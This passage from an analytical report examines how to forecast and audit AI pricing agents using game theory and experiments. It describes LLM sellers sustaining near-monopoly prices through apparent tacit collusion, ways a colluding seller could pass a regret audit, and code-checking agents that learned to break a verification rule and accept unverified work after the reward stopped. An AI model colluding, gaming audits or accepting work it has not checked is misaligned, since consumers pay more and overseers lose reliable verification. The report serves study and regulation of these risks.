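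An agent also stops accumulating what it learns when its context is full or a new instance starts. If it starts again every 100 rounds, its guarantee never improves on that of a 100-round learner, which with 21 prices is 35 percent of the maximum payoff. A written memory can carry results over, but the agent then learns from what the summary keeps. Bichler and colleagues found that the form of the record alone can change prices a great deal. The model may also give too much weight to the first and latest rounds, as the models Sobotka and colleagues examined did, whereas exponential weights counts every round equally.

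A short memory keeps an agent from learning the market well, but it also limits how much an opponent can earn from the agent's history. Suppose the learner in the Up-and-Down game plays whichever action did best over the last 100 rounds. After the leader switches to Down, Left loses its lead within about 10 rounds, and Mid overtakes Right after about 50. The leader earns 2 per round for only about 40 rounds, or 80 in total instead of 900. If the leader goes back to Up to prepare another attempt, its losses while the learner's window refills are larger than what it gained.

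### Measuring an agent's regret

Given these doubts, the forecaster should measure regret in her own market before she relies on it. She needs a log of prices and an estimate of demand:

1. For every round, calculate what each available price would have earned against the rivals' actual prices.
2. Add up these payoffs for each fixed price, take the best total, subtract what the agent earned and divide by the number of rounds. The result is the regret.
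3. Group the rounds by the price the agent chose. In each group, find the best replacement for that price and the gain from using it. The sum of these gains, divided by the number of rounds, is the swap regret.
4. Repeat the calculation for longer and longer stretches of the log.

An ordinary market may never reveal the agent's weaknesses, so she should also simulate it on payoff sequences designed to expose them, such as payoffs that alternate every round or reverse halfway through. An error in the demand estimate will look like regret, so she should check that estimate before drawing any of these conclusions.

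| What the log shows | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Both measures fall toward zero | Average play is close to a correlated equilibrium if the rivals' logs show the same |
| Regret is low but swap regret stays high | Only the coarse forecast holds, and a patient opponent may be able to exploit the agent |
| Regret jumps after every restart | The agent's memory isn't carrying over what it learned |
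| Regret stays high while profits are also high | The agents may be responding to one another's threats and rewards |
| Regret stays high and profits are low | The agent isn't learning, or it is pursuing something other than profit |

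## Predicting agents that reward and punish one another over time

Low regret is the wrong assumption for sellers that keep their prices high to avoid a price war. To predict what sellers will do when they can start such a war, the forecaster has to treat all the rounds as one game.

### How a threat can keep prices high

In a repeated game, the same players play a one-round game repeatedly and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, taking into account the chance that the game ends first. A seller that values next week's profit at 99 percent of this week's, and sees a 10 percent chance of leaving the market before then, has a δ of about 0.89.

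Suppose each seller prices high as long as both have always done so, and prices low forever after the first low price. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 12 once and 4 in every later round, which is worth 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Staying high is at least as good if

8 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

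The threat is credible because once both sellers price low, neither gains by raising its price alone. Under the search-ranking rule from the start of the report, a seller gains 6 from undercutting instead of 4, so the required δ rises to 0.6.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. A price war of T rounds costs the undercutter 4 in each round, so it deters undercutting if δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ 1. One round is never enough in this game, but two are enough if δ is at least 0.62. The threat does require that the sellers not know which round will be the last. If they know, both price low in that round, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone. Since they will price low in the last round whatever happens before it, the threat of punishment can't deter undercutting in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

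AI agents add a complication, because someone may reset them. Suppose that after each round there is a chance w that both agents lose their memories and go back to the high price. Let D be what a seller loses, over all future rounds, by being in a price war instead of a peaceful market. It loses 4 this round, and the war continues only if no wipe occurs:

D = 4 + δ(1 − w)D, so D = 4 / (1 − δ(1 − w)).

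Undercutting gains 4 now and leads to a war with probability 1 − w. It doesn't pay if δ(1 − w)D ≥ 4, which simplifies to

δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, the agents can sustain high prices for any w up to about 0.44, so an operator who wiped both agents every third week on average would still leave them an incentive to price high. If wiped agents restarted with the low price and stayed there, the condition would be the same, but high prices would end at the first wipe. The forecaster therefore needs to know which price an agent sets first after a wipe.

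### Why the theory permits too much

At δ = 0.9, always pricing high and always pricing low are both equilibria. The folk theorem shows that there are many more. Under mild conditions, patient players can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play produces, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the pricing game, a seller can always get 4 by pricing low, so no equilibrium gives a seller an average payoff of less than 4.

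The sellers could, for example, take turns undercutting and average 7 each. Or B could price high every week while A alternates between high and low, so that A averages 10 and B averages 5. B accepts this because if it stopped pricing high, both would price low and it would get 4. Sellers can also divide a market instead of raising prices together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory each specialised in different goods without communicating directly.

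The theory allows A an average profit of anything from 4 to more than 10, so it can't be used to forecast A's profit. A forecaster can still use it to rule out high prices among impatient sellers and to decide what to look for, such as a response to undercutting. To narrow the range further, the forecaster needs evidence about where the agents start and how they react.

### Games with a changing state

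Many markets aren't the same from week to week, because stock runs down or demand changes. A stochastic game adds a state, which determines the payoffs. The current state and the players' actions together set the probabilities of the next state. A Markov strategy chooses an action from the current state alone, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of such strategies in which each is a best response from every state. Given the others' strategies, player i's value in state s satisfies

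Vᵢ(s) = max over a of [uᵢ(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vᵢ(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose a seller that undercuts its rival sells out, has nothing to sell the following week, and is restocked the week after. Undercutting earns 12 and then nothing, while staying high earns 8 in both weeks. If the rival prices high whenever both have stock, pricing high is a best response if 8 + 8δ ≥ 12, which again means δ ≥ 0.5. But here neither seller threatens to punish the other, so erasing the agents' memories every night wouldn't lower prices.

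The forecaster's choice of state therefore strongly affects her prediction. In the plain pricing game, nothing changes between rounds, so in the only Markov perfect equilibrium the agents always set the low price. If she adds last week's prices to the state, the agents can punish one another again. The state should contain everything an agent can use when it chooses, including its notes.

### From Q-learning to GPT-4

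The best-known early evidence that software can find such strategies for itself comes from Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who in 2020 had two Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, p) of the discounted profit from charging price p in state s. After earning profit π and reaching state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·[π + δ·max over p′ of Q(s′, p′)],

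where α controls how fast new results replace old ones. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another.

The two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. The one-round equilibrium price was about 1.47, and a price of about 1.93 would have maximised their joint profit. The algorithms used the previous round's prices as the state and settled above the equilibrium price without communicating. They responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several rounds. Hartline notes that someone reading the source code of such an algorithm would find no intent to collude. But these algorithms needed long and costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

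Language models can keep prices high without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and its own written plans and insights. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. With the first, which repeated the importance of profit, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. With the second, which included the point that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the one-round equilibrium.

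GPT-4 is long out of date, but the team's 2026 revision repeats the test with GPT-5.2, which has also been superseded. GPT-5.2 set a median price of 1.72, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned the markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The replacement also erased the agent's insights, but the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so losing the insights can't fully explain the changes.

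They also measured how agents responded to each other's prices. Under the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower, and part of the change carried over into later rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) presents the two findings together as evidence that agents avoid cutting prices partly because they expect retaliation.

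The measured retaliation is very weak, though. In this market, a seller that cuts its price by 0.10 from the monopoly level for one round earns about 13 percent more in that round. If its rival responds only as strongly as these averages, the seller's losses over all later rounds total about 3 percent of one round's profit. Either the agents would respond more strongly to a deep cut than to ordinary price movements, or they avoid price wars that their rivals wouldn't start.

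### Four sellers on different models

These experiments mostly paired identical agents, whereas real competitors buy software from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a version of the same market, using the cheapest models from four providers with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. It tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The agents saw the last 20 rounds and their own short notes, but did not know how many rounds the game would last.

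With four sellers, the one-round equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Collusion should be harder, because each seller gives up more by not undercutting. If sellers punish an undercut by charging the one-round equilibrium price forever, the δ needed to sustain collusion rises from about 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.56 with four.

The table gives results for the last 50 rounds. The collusion index is 0 at the one-round equilibrium profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

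| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
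| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The index for the GPT sellers is negative because prices in most of their markets drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. A forecaster who tracked only profits would have mistaken this for competition.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. The effects for particular pairs are less certain, since none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

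A market's final prices seem to have depended largely on its sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before they mostly stopped falling. During those rounds, both Gemini and Claude agents lowered their price in the round after a new undercut about half the time. Afterwards, Gemini agents did so 22 percent of the time and Claude agents 18 percent.

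The undercutters profited from this. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, DeepSeek's prices averaged 1.79 and Gemini's 1.85, and DeepSeek earned considerably more. If Gemini had been following a trigger strategy, it would have started a price war. But Lee counted any new price gap of at least 0.01 as an undercut, so these figures don't show how the agents would respond to a large one.

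How often the agents mentioned price wars was also a poor guide to prices. The phrase appeared in 53 percent of DeepSeek's notes and only 4 percent of Claude's, although markets with four Claude agents had much higher prices than markets with four DeepSeek agents. Lee expects the ranking of these models to go out of date quickly. Opening prices may remain important for longer, and an operator can measure them easily by starting fresh agents in a copy of her market.

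### When the reward stops

Collusion that depends only on payoffs should end when the reward is removed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this outside pricing. Two agents checked computer code and then judged each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log was always too long for the messages the agents could send. An agent earned 10 points when its verdict matched whether the work was correct. Accepting usually earned the points, so pairs learned to break the rule and accept work without seeing the complete log.

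For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

| After collusion had formed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
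| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often came back. With Gemini, it re-formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs when one colluder stayed, but in only 4 of 15 when both agents were new. According to earlier work that Cahyono cites, collusion between Q-learning agents instead tends to break down with a new rival, because each agent learns a strategy fitted to one rival.

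The experiment suggests that a habit stored in an agent's history can outlast the payoffs that created it. It isn't evidence of trigger strategies, because accepting raised an agent's own expected reward whatever its partner did, so neither agent had to threaten the other to get it to accept. Persistence also depended on the task. When Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion, though this test used only five histories.

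Wiping memory worked because fresh agents obeyed the rule, but in pricing it may end collusion and push prices even higher. Cahyono also ran a small pilot in the two-seller market with GPT-6 Luna, in which prices near the monopoly level formed in three of five markets. Prices were at that level in all 30 of the following rounds when both agents kept their memories, but in only 1 of 30 when both were new, because the new agents opened near the price ceiling in their prompt.

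### Punishment or poor exploration

Economists disagree about whether algorithms charge high prices because they have learned to punish price cuts or because they have misjudged which price is more profitable. Such a misjudgement can happen even if the algorithms don't remember what their rivals did. Suppose each seller in the two-price game records only its average profit from each price. After a spell of low prices, both sellers' averages for the low price are 4. If their averages for the high price are still 6 from earlier rounds, both switch to the high price around the same time and earn 8. Their averages for the low price remain at 4, so neither switches back. A seller that charged the low price while its rival charged the high one would earn 12, but sellers rarely try this.

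The mistake is to treat the profit from a price as independent of what the rival was doing at the time. Hartline describes simulations by Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which this mistake led Q-learning algorithms to prices above the competitive level. The algorithms kept no record of past rounds, so they couldn't have punished a rival for its earlier prices. John Asker and colleagues found that similar algorithms priced competitively when they learned from what every price would have earned, but not when they learned only from the result of the price they had chosen.

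The explanations lead to different forecasts when something in the market changes.

| Change | If punishment keeps prices high | If poor exploration does |
|---|---|---|
| One agent undercuts | Rivals cut sharply, then return to the high price | Rivals react little, or drift to a new price |
| Agents can't see one another's prices | Prices fall | Prices change little |
| Agents see what every price would have earned | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |
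| Future profits count for much less | Prices fall | Prices change little |

In four of Lee's 20 markets with only Gemini agents, poor exploration is a much better explanation. The sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each earned less than half of the one-round equilibrium profit. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much in that round. A permanent return to equilibrium pricing would have more than doubled everyone's profits, so patient, well-informed sellers wouldn't fear such a price war.

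The evidence on GPT-4 is more mixed, since its plans about price wars did affect its prices. Bichler and colleagues also found that hiding the rival's price was among the changes that mattered most, which would fit either punishment or simple imitation. The same agent could punish at some times and imitate at others, so a forecaster should test the agents she expects to face.

### Forcing an agent to undercut

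The most direct test is to make one agent deviate and watch the others. Software agents make this practical because a researcher can save a market and restart it from the same point:

1. Run the market until prices settle, and save every agent's history and notes.
2. Restart it twice, once unchanged and once with one agent forced to undercut for a single round.
3. Let all agents choose freely afterwards, and compare the rivals' prices in the two versions.
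4. Add up the deviating agent's discounted profits in both versions.
5. Repeat from several saved markets and with cuts of different sizes.

The fourth step settles whether a response deters. In the two-price game with δ = 0.9, a three-round price war costs the undercutter about 9.8, far more than the 4 it gained. If rivals respond only one time in five, and only for one round, the expected cost is about 0.7, so an agent that understood this would undercut.

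When one agent is forced to cut its price and a rival cuts too, the rival may be punishing it or may just be competing for lost customers. A punishing agent should return to the high price afterwards, as Calvano's algorithms did. If prices stay low, the forced cut may have shown the agents that lower prices are more profitable.

If the agents are language models, the intervention can also disturb the forced agent, which will see a price in its history that contradicts its plan and may react to the contradiction. The researcher can reduce this problem by testing a version with an altered plan and by basing her conclusions mainly on the agents she did not force.

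### Auditing regret from sales records

A regulator usually can't restart a live market or force a seller to cut its price. Looking for secret agreements won't help much either. US law has long relied on banning them, but pricing algorithms can raise prices without them, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains. In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a test that needs only data on what a seller did. They call a seller competitive if its swap regret shrinks toward zero. Swap regret is how much the seller could have gained by replacing each price it used with a better one every time it used that price.

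For each price, the auditor uses the rounds in which the seller charged it to estimate what the seller would have earned by charging it throughout. The seller's cost may be private, so the auditor looks for the cost that gives the seller the lowest swap regret. With high probability, the test passes a seller whose regret is below a chosen target r and fails one whose regret is above 2r. Sellers may use private information about demand, and any seller can pass by using a suitable learning algorithm, whatever its rivals do.

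Sellers that always price high in the two-price game fail the audit, because each would have earned 4 more per round by undercutting. They fail whether they are punishing undercutters or have learned badly. The audit distinguishes competitive from uncompetitive behaviour, but finding the cause still requires forcing a seller to undercut. The cause affects the remedy, because better demand data could correct a seller that explores too little but wouldn't change one that prices high to avoid retaliation.

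The test can also need a lot of data. The number of rounds grows in proportion to

(k·P / (m·r))² · log(k/f),

where k is the number of prices, P the highest price, m the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price, and f the accepted chance of error. With two prices, m = 0.1 and a target of a tenth of the highest price, the squared part is 40,000. With 21 prices and m = 0.01, it is 441 million. These figures leave out a constant, so they indicate only how fast the requirement grows. A seller that never changes its price, as many of Lee's Claude agents did after round 30, gives this version of the test nothing to work with. Later work by Hartline and colleagues relaxes the assumptions about exploration and fixed price levels.

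Even with enough data, a colluding seller can pass if the auditor doesn't know its cost. In the earlier market, seller 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, each unit costs 3 and the competitive price is 6. If both sellers charge 7, each seller's best response would be 6.25, and its regret is about 1.1 per round. But if the cost were 4.5, the best response would be 7. The auditor would therefore infer a cost of 4.5, find no regret and pass both sellers. Hartline reports simulations in which Q-learning algorithms passed for this reason. With invoices or other evidence of costs, the auditor would find the error.

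An honest seller can also fail the audit if the auditor models the game incorrectly. In the market where undercutting empties a seller's shelves for a week, calculating regret from single rounds gives 4 for each high-priced seller, although neither is threatening the other. Before accusing anyone, the auditor would have to subtract the profit lost during that week from the gain from undercutting.

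## Checking what the agents know, remember and share

A forecaster can be wrong about what AI agents know, remember and share. Equilibrium calculations usually assume that players start from the same beliefs, understand the same rules, see only their own data, forget nothing and choose independently. People break these assumptions too, but an AI agent can also run as several copies at once, lose its memory between two decisions or show its code to a rival.

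### Beliefs and rules

Players have a common prior if they all assign the same probabilities to one another's types before seeing any private information. Any later disagreement then comes only from their private information. Agents built on different models have learned from different text, and their prompts may add other beliefs.

The brand-protecting agent from the start of the report, which counts pricing low as a loss of 3, does better pricing high if it expects its rival to price low more than half the time. Suppose 80 percent of rivals care only about profit, and so always price low, while the rest price high. The agent prices high if it knows this, but low if it thinks the share of low-pricing rivals is 30 percent. In the second case, a forecaster who assumed the agent knew the true share would wrongly predict a high price.

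Hadfield and Koh point out that few researchers have studied whether AI agents' beliefs are stable or accurate, or what agents believe about one another's beliefs. A forecaster can measure a belief by offering the agent a choice between a bet on a rival's price and a lottery with known odds, then changing the odds until the agent switches. This is more reliable than asking the agent what it believes, because agents don't always act on the beliefs they state. If the agents' beliefs differ, the forecaster can give each agent its own prior in the model, or the designer can look for a mechanism that doesn't require a common prior.

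The rules are common knowledge if every player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on. An AI agent reads the rules in its own prompt and usually can't see the other agents' prompts.

Suppose the marketplace will close in two weeks and both sellers' agents know it. If this were common knowledge, both would price low in both weeks. But seller A's agent suspects that B's agent hasn't heard, and will price high until someone undercuts it. If that's right, A earns 8 + 12 = 20 by undercutting only in the last week, and 12 + 4 = 16 by undercutting now. If B does know and undercuts now, A earns 2 + 4 = 6 by waiting and 4 + 4 = 8 by undercutting now. Waiting is better if A puts the chance that B hasn't heard above one in three. B's agent may reason the same way, so prices can stay high for another week although both agents know the closing date.

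Quizzing each agent on the rules won't reveal this problem. She also has to ask what the agent thinks its rivals have been told.

### What each agent can see

Forecasts with private signals assume that each agent sees only its own signal. A shared tool, a common log or an unplanned message can make this assumption false. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in one test had been in contact with one another.

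A leaked bid can produce results that look like collusion. Suppose two agents bid for an advertising slot, each has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium each bids half its value, and the platform collects 3.33 on average. Now suppose one agent can see the other's bid and bids a cent more whenever the slot is worth that much to it. The uninformed agent still does best to bid half its value, even if it knows about the leak. The price is therefore always about half the uninformed agent's value, and the platform collects only 2.50 on average. The informed agent wins three quarters of the auctions. An operator might suspect that the two had agreed to bid low, although the leak leaves one of them worse off.

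To look for leaks, she can run a copy of the market, plant a false figure in one agent's private data, and compare the other agents' behaviour with and without the figure. She should keep that agent's bids the same in both runs. Otherwise the others could infer something about the figure from its bids, which would not be a leak.

### Copies that err together

Most equilibrium forecasts also treat the players' choices as independent, given what each has seen, but agents that share a model may make the same mistake on the same input. Suppose ten buyers each use an agent that buys a counterfeit with probability 0.1.

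| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no error | 35% | 90% |
| Chance of four or more errors | 1.3% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten err | 0.00000001% (10⁻¹⁰) | 10% |

A forecast of the average number of errors is right whether the agents' errors are independent or identical. But if the errors are identical, a platform that assumed they were independent and kept enough money to refund three buyers would run short about eight times as often as it expected. Even partial dependence makes simultaneous errors much more likely. If the agents share a single error draw 30 percent of the time and err independently otherwise, the chance that all ten err is still 3 percent.

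Hadfield and Koh argue that copying one agent within and between firms could make the whole economy more fragile. They compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that erased about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They argue by analogy and do not measure how strongly the errors of today's agents are correlated. The closest evidence so far is Foster's finding that copies of Gemma, given the same prompt, always chose the same action when neither action had an advantage.

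The forecaster can easily measure the correlation by giving two agents the same 1,000 cases and counting how often both err. If each agent errs in 10% of cases, she should see about 10 joint errors if the agents are independent and about 100 if they're identical. The prompts and data should match those the agents will have in use, because different inputs can make two copies of the same model behave differently. Buying from different vendors may not reduce the correlation much. In rock-paper-scissors, programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to one frontier model predicted the play of two others almost as well.

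### Agents that forget

A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has learned or done in the game. The formal condition, given in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), is that a player must have observed and done the same things on the way to any two situations it can't tell apart. An agent that starts a new session without its notes breaks this condition.

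A plan that depends on random choices can fail if the agent forgets what it chose. Suppose a marketplace's inspection agent must find counterfeits that a seller has hidden in one of two warehouses, and an inspection works only if the agent visits the same warehouse two days in a row. An agent with memory can toss a coin to choose a warehouse on the first day and return there on the second, so it finds the goods half the time wherever the seller hides them. An agent that forgets the first visit has to toss again on the second day. It finds the goods only a quarter of the time, and weighting the coin differently can't guarantee a higher success rate.

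This difference also matters for the mathematics. A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan once, at the start, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. Harold Kuhn published a theorem in 1953 showing that the two produce the same outcomes in games with perfect recall, so forecasters usually pick whichever is easier to calculate. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) points out that a mixed strategy presupposes memory, since a player has to follow the same plan at later decisions. A forecaster who modelled the forgetful inspector with a mixed strategy would expect twice as many successful inspections as the marketplace would get.

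Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that a player's gain from perfect recall can be unbounded. For instance, if the inspection in the warehouse example took ten days, an agent with memory would still succeed half the time, but a forgetful one could guarantee only 1 success in 1,024. Two copies of the agent that work on different days without contact face the same difficulty as one forgetful agent. Such a team with a common goal can count as a single player with imperfect recall, and *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) also treats teams this way.

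A worse form of forgetting is absentmindedness, in which a player can't tell whether it has already made a decision. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats it as a special case of imperfect recall. Suppose a purchasing agent restarts once during a task, sees the same prompt both times and should place exactly one order. Always ordering would result in two orders and never ordering in none, so its best strategy is to order with probability 1/2 each time, which results in exactly one order half the time. A counter of past actions would solve the problem, even if the agent remembered nothing else.

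Many agents consult only part of their memory, for instance by retrieving a few old records before each decision. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) shows that decision-makers who recall a random subset of their experience can make choices that look random. If a supplier fails on 20 percent of orders and a purchasing agent recalls five past orders at random, about a third of the time it recalls no failure and may treat the supplier as perfectly reliable. A longer history doesn't change that share. A forecaster might mistake this variation for the payoff-sensitive noise of the logit model, but she can distinguish the two by letting the agent retrieve more records, which should make its choices steadier if memory is the cause.

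An agent that sees exactly the last K rounds is simpler to model, because those rounds can serve as the state of a stochastic game. With two sellers and two prices, three rounds give 64 possible histories, but the 20 rounds that Lee's agents saw would give about 1.1 trillion. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) derives best responses and equilibria for such players. It also discusses why responding optimally becomes computationally hard if the opponent draws one of several such strategies at the start, since the player must then work out which one it is facing.

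To test an agent's recall, the forecaster can put it in the same situation after two different histories. If the histories should affect its choices but don't, the agent has either forgotten the difference or is ignoring it. Asking it to report the earlier events helps to show which.

### Memory as a move in the game

Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent might also decline to store new data to gain a strategic advantage. This can work in a game because an agent's ignorance can change what the others do. An agent acting alone would gain nothing from it, since it can always ignore what it knows.

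Suppose a part costs a supplier 2 and is worth 10 to a buyer, and the supplier makes one final offer. A buyer's agent that reads every offer will accept anything below 10, so the supplier asks for almost 10. If the agent can prove to the supplier that it deletes any offer above 6 unread, the supplier does best to ask for 6, and the buyer gains 4. A supplier that doesn't know about the deletion still asks for almost 10, and both sides lose the deal.

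*Conditional Recall* (2025) models a player who can decide in advance which of its own actions to forget and can't recover those memories later. An AI agent might be able to recover them, because a deleted record can survive in a log or a backup. For games in which someone designs the agents' memories, Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a solution concept in 2025 called memory correlated equilibrium. Hadfield and Koh think choosing the right equilibrium concept for such games is difficult, both technically and philosophically.

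The forecaster should find out who can change an agent's memory settings and whether the other players can observe the change. If the principals control the settings, she can treat them as moves in the principals' game, as she did with the agents' goals. Memory can also help agents keep colluding from one round to the next, so a seller may have several reasons to choose a particular setting.

### Agents that read one another's code

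In the games so far, a player could see at most what another player did. If sellers can read each other's pricing programs, a program can respond to its rival's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for this case in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other programs' code as input and outputs an action, and in equilibrium no player gains by submitting a different program.

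*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the two-price game, cooperating means pricing high. If both sellers submit this program, each earns 8. If only one does, the other faces a low price and earns at most 4. High prices are therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, with no later rounds in which to punish a seller for pricing low.

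Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games. Like the one for repeated games, it sets a minimum payoff for each player but permits both high and low prices, which limits its use in forecasting.

The equilibrium is also fragile. If two programmers write the same program with different spacing, the programs will price low against each other. Other researchers have proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will, but proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

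A third approach is to simulate the other program. In a version that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Suppose both sellers submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each simulated program may start another simulation, but the chain ends when one of them prices high outright, which takes nine simulations on average. Every program above it in the chain copies the high price, so both sellers price high. Against a seller that always prices low, the program prices high only 10 percent of the time. That seller earns 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8, less than the 8 from cooperating. Unlike the first program, this one responds identically to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs.

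With three players, the method may never finish. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. In Cooper and colleagues' version, each program first draws the number of earlier rounds in an imagined repeated game, then runs all the programs on those rounds and responds to the resulting history. Each simulated program gets a smaller number, so the process ends. No program can determine whether it is the real one, just as sellers in a repeated game don't know which round will be the last.

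This method can support any achievable payoffs above each player's minimum, but only if all programs can read the same random numbers. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. If one defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. A program that defects three times in four earns at least 10.66 on average against programs using this method without shared random numbers. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so their simulations may show it cooperating when it is really defecting, and they often fail to hire the lawyer together.

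Real agents can verify much less than these programs can. Hadfield and Koh note that leading developers train their models in secret, and that even with access, nobody can explain why the models behave as they do. A seller could pay for access to the model its rival uses and ask it for a price. But the seller would also need the rival's prompt, tools and memory, and proof that the agent using them sets the rival's prices. In 2025 Hadfield and Koh wrote that systems for identifying and registering AI agents were still missing.

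Prompts and short pricing rules are easier to share. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a program game could describe people who write prompts for language models to carry out, or smart contracts, which are agreements that run as code. An operator should therefore find out whether sellers can read one another's prompts or rules. In a test market, she can first edit a rule without changing its behaviour, such as by adding a comment. If a rival's price changes, the rival's agent is probably comparing text. She can then change what the rule would do in a situation that hasn't yet occurred. A response to that edit suggests the rival's agent is predicting behaviour from the code.

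### The same information but different computing power

Two agents with the same information can still differ in how much they can compute. Li and Deng (2025) isolate this difference in *Will AI Trade?* by giving both players full knowledge of the game and limiting only the complexity of their plans. Each player commits to a sequence of moves that repeats forever, and the length of the repeating part measures the player's computing power.

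Their example is ordinary matching pennies, in which player 1 earns 1 if the coins match and player 2 earns 1 if they don't. Suppose player 1 repeats heads, tails and player 2 repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each move in player 1's cycle meets each move in player 2's cycle once, and each player wins three times. Player 1 could win four times by always playing tails, so it could gain 1/6 per round. With longer cycles of slightly different lengths, the players can bring this possible gain as close to zero as they like.

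If two players repeat their moves in cycles of equal length, however long, the same pairs of moves recur. One player wins at most half the rounds and could gain at least 1/2 by switching to a sequence that wins every round. Li and Deng prove that two players with nearly equal and growing power can reach equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their cycle lengths always differ from some point on.

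That theorem requires players to use all their computing power. If they can use less, matching pennies has no equilibrium. The player with the longer cycle can shorten it to match the other's and win every round. If it was winning less than two thirds of rounds, this raises its share by more than 1/3. If it was already winning at least two thirds, the other player can raise its own share by at least 1/3 by reversing all its moves.

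The paper's title refers to the no-trade theorem, under which rational agents with a common prior won't trade on private information, because an agent's willingness to trade reveals what it knows. Li and Deng interpret the absence of equilibrium as trade driven by computation, which uses "trade" loosely because the players exchange nothing. The result depends on players that can only repeat a cycle. Two agents with a source of random numbers could each play heads half the time, and neither could gain by changing. Still, a forecaster should record each agent's reasoning budget along with its information, and check whether raising one agent's budget changes how the agents play.

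### A market in which verification didn't help

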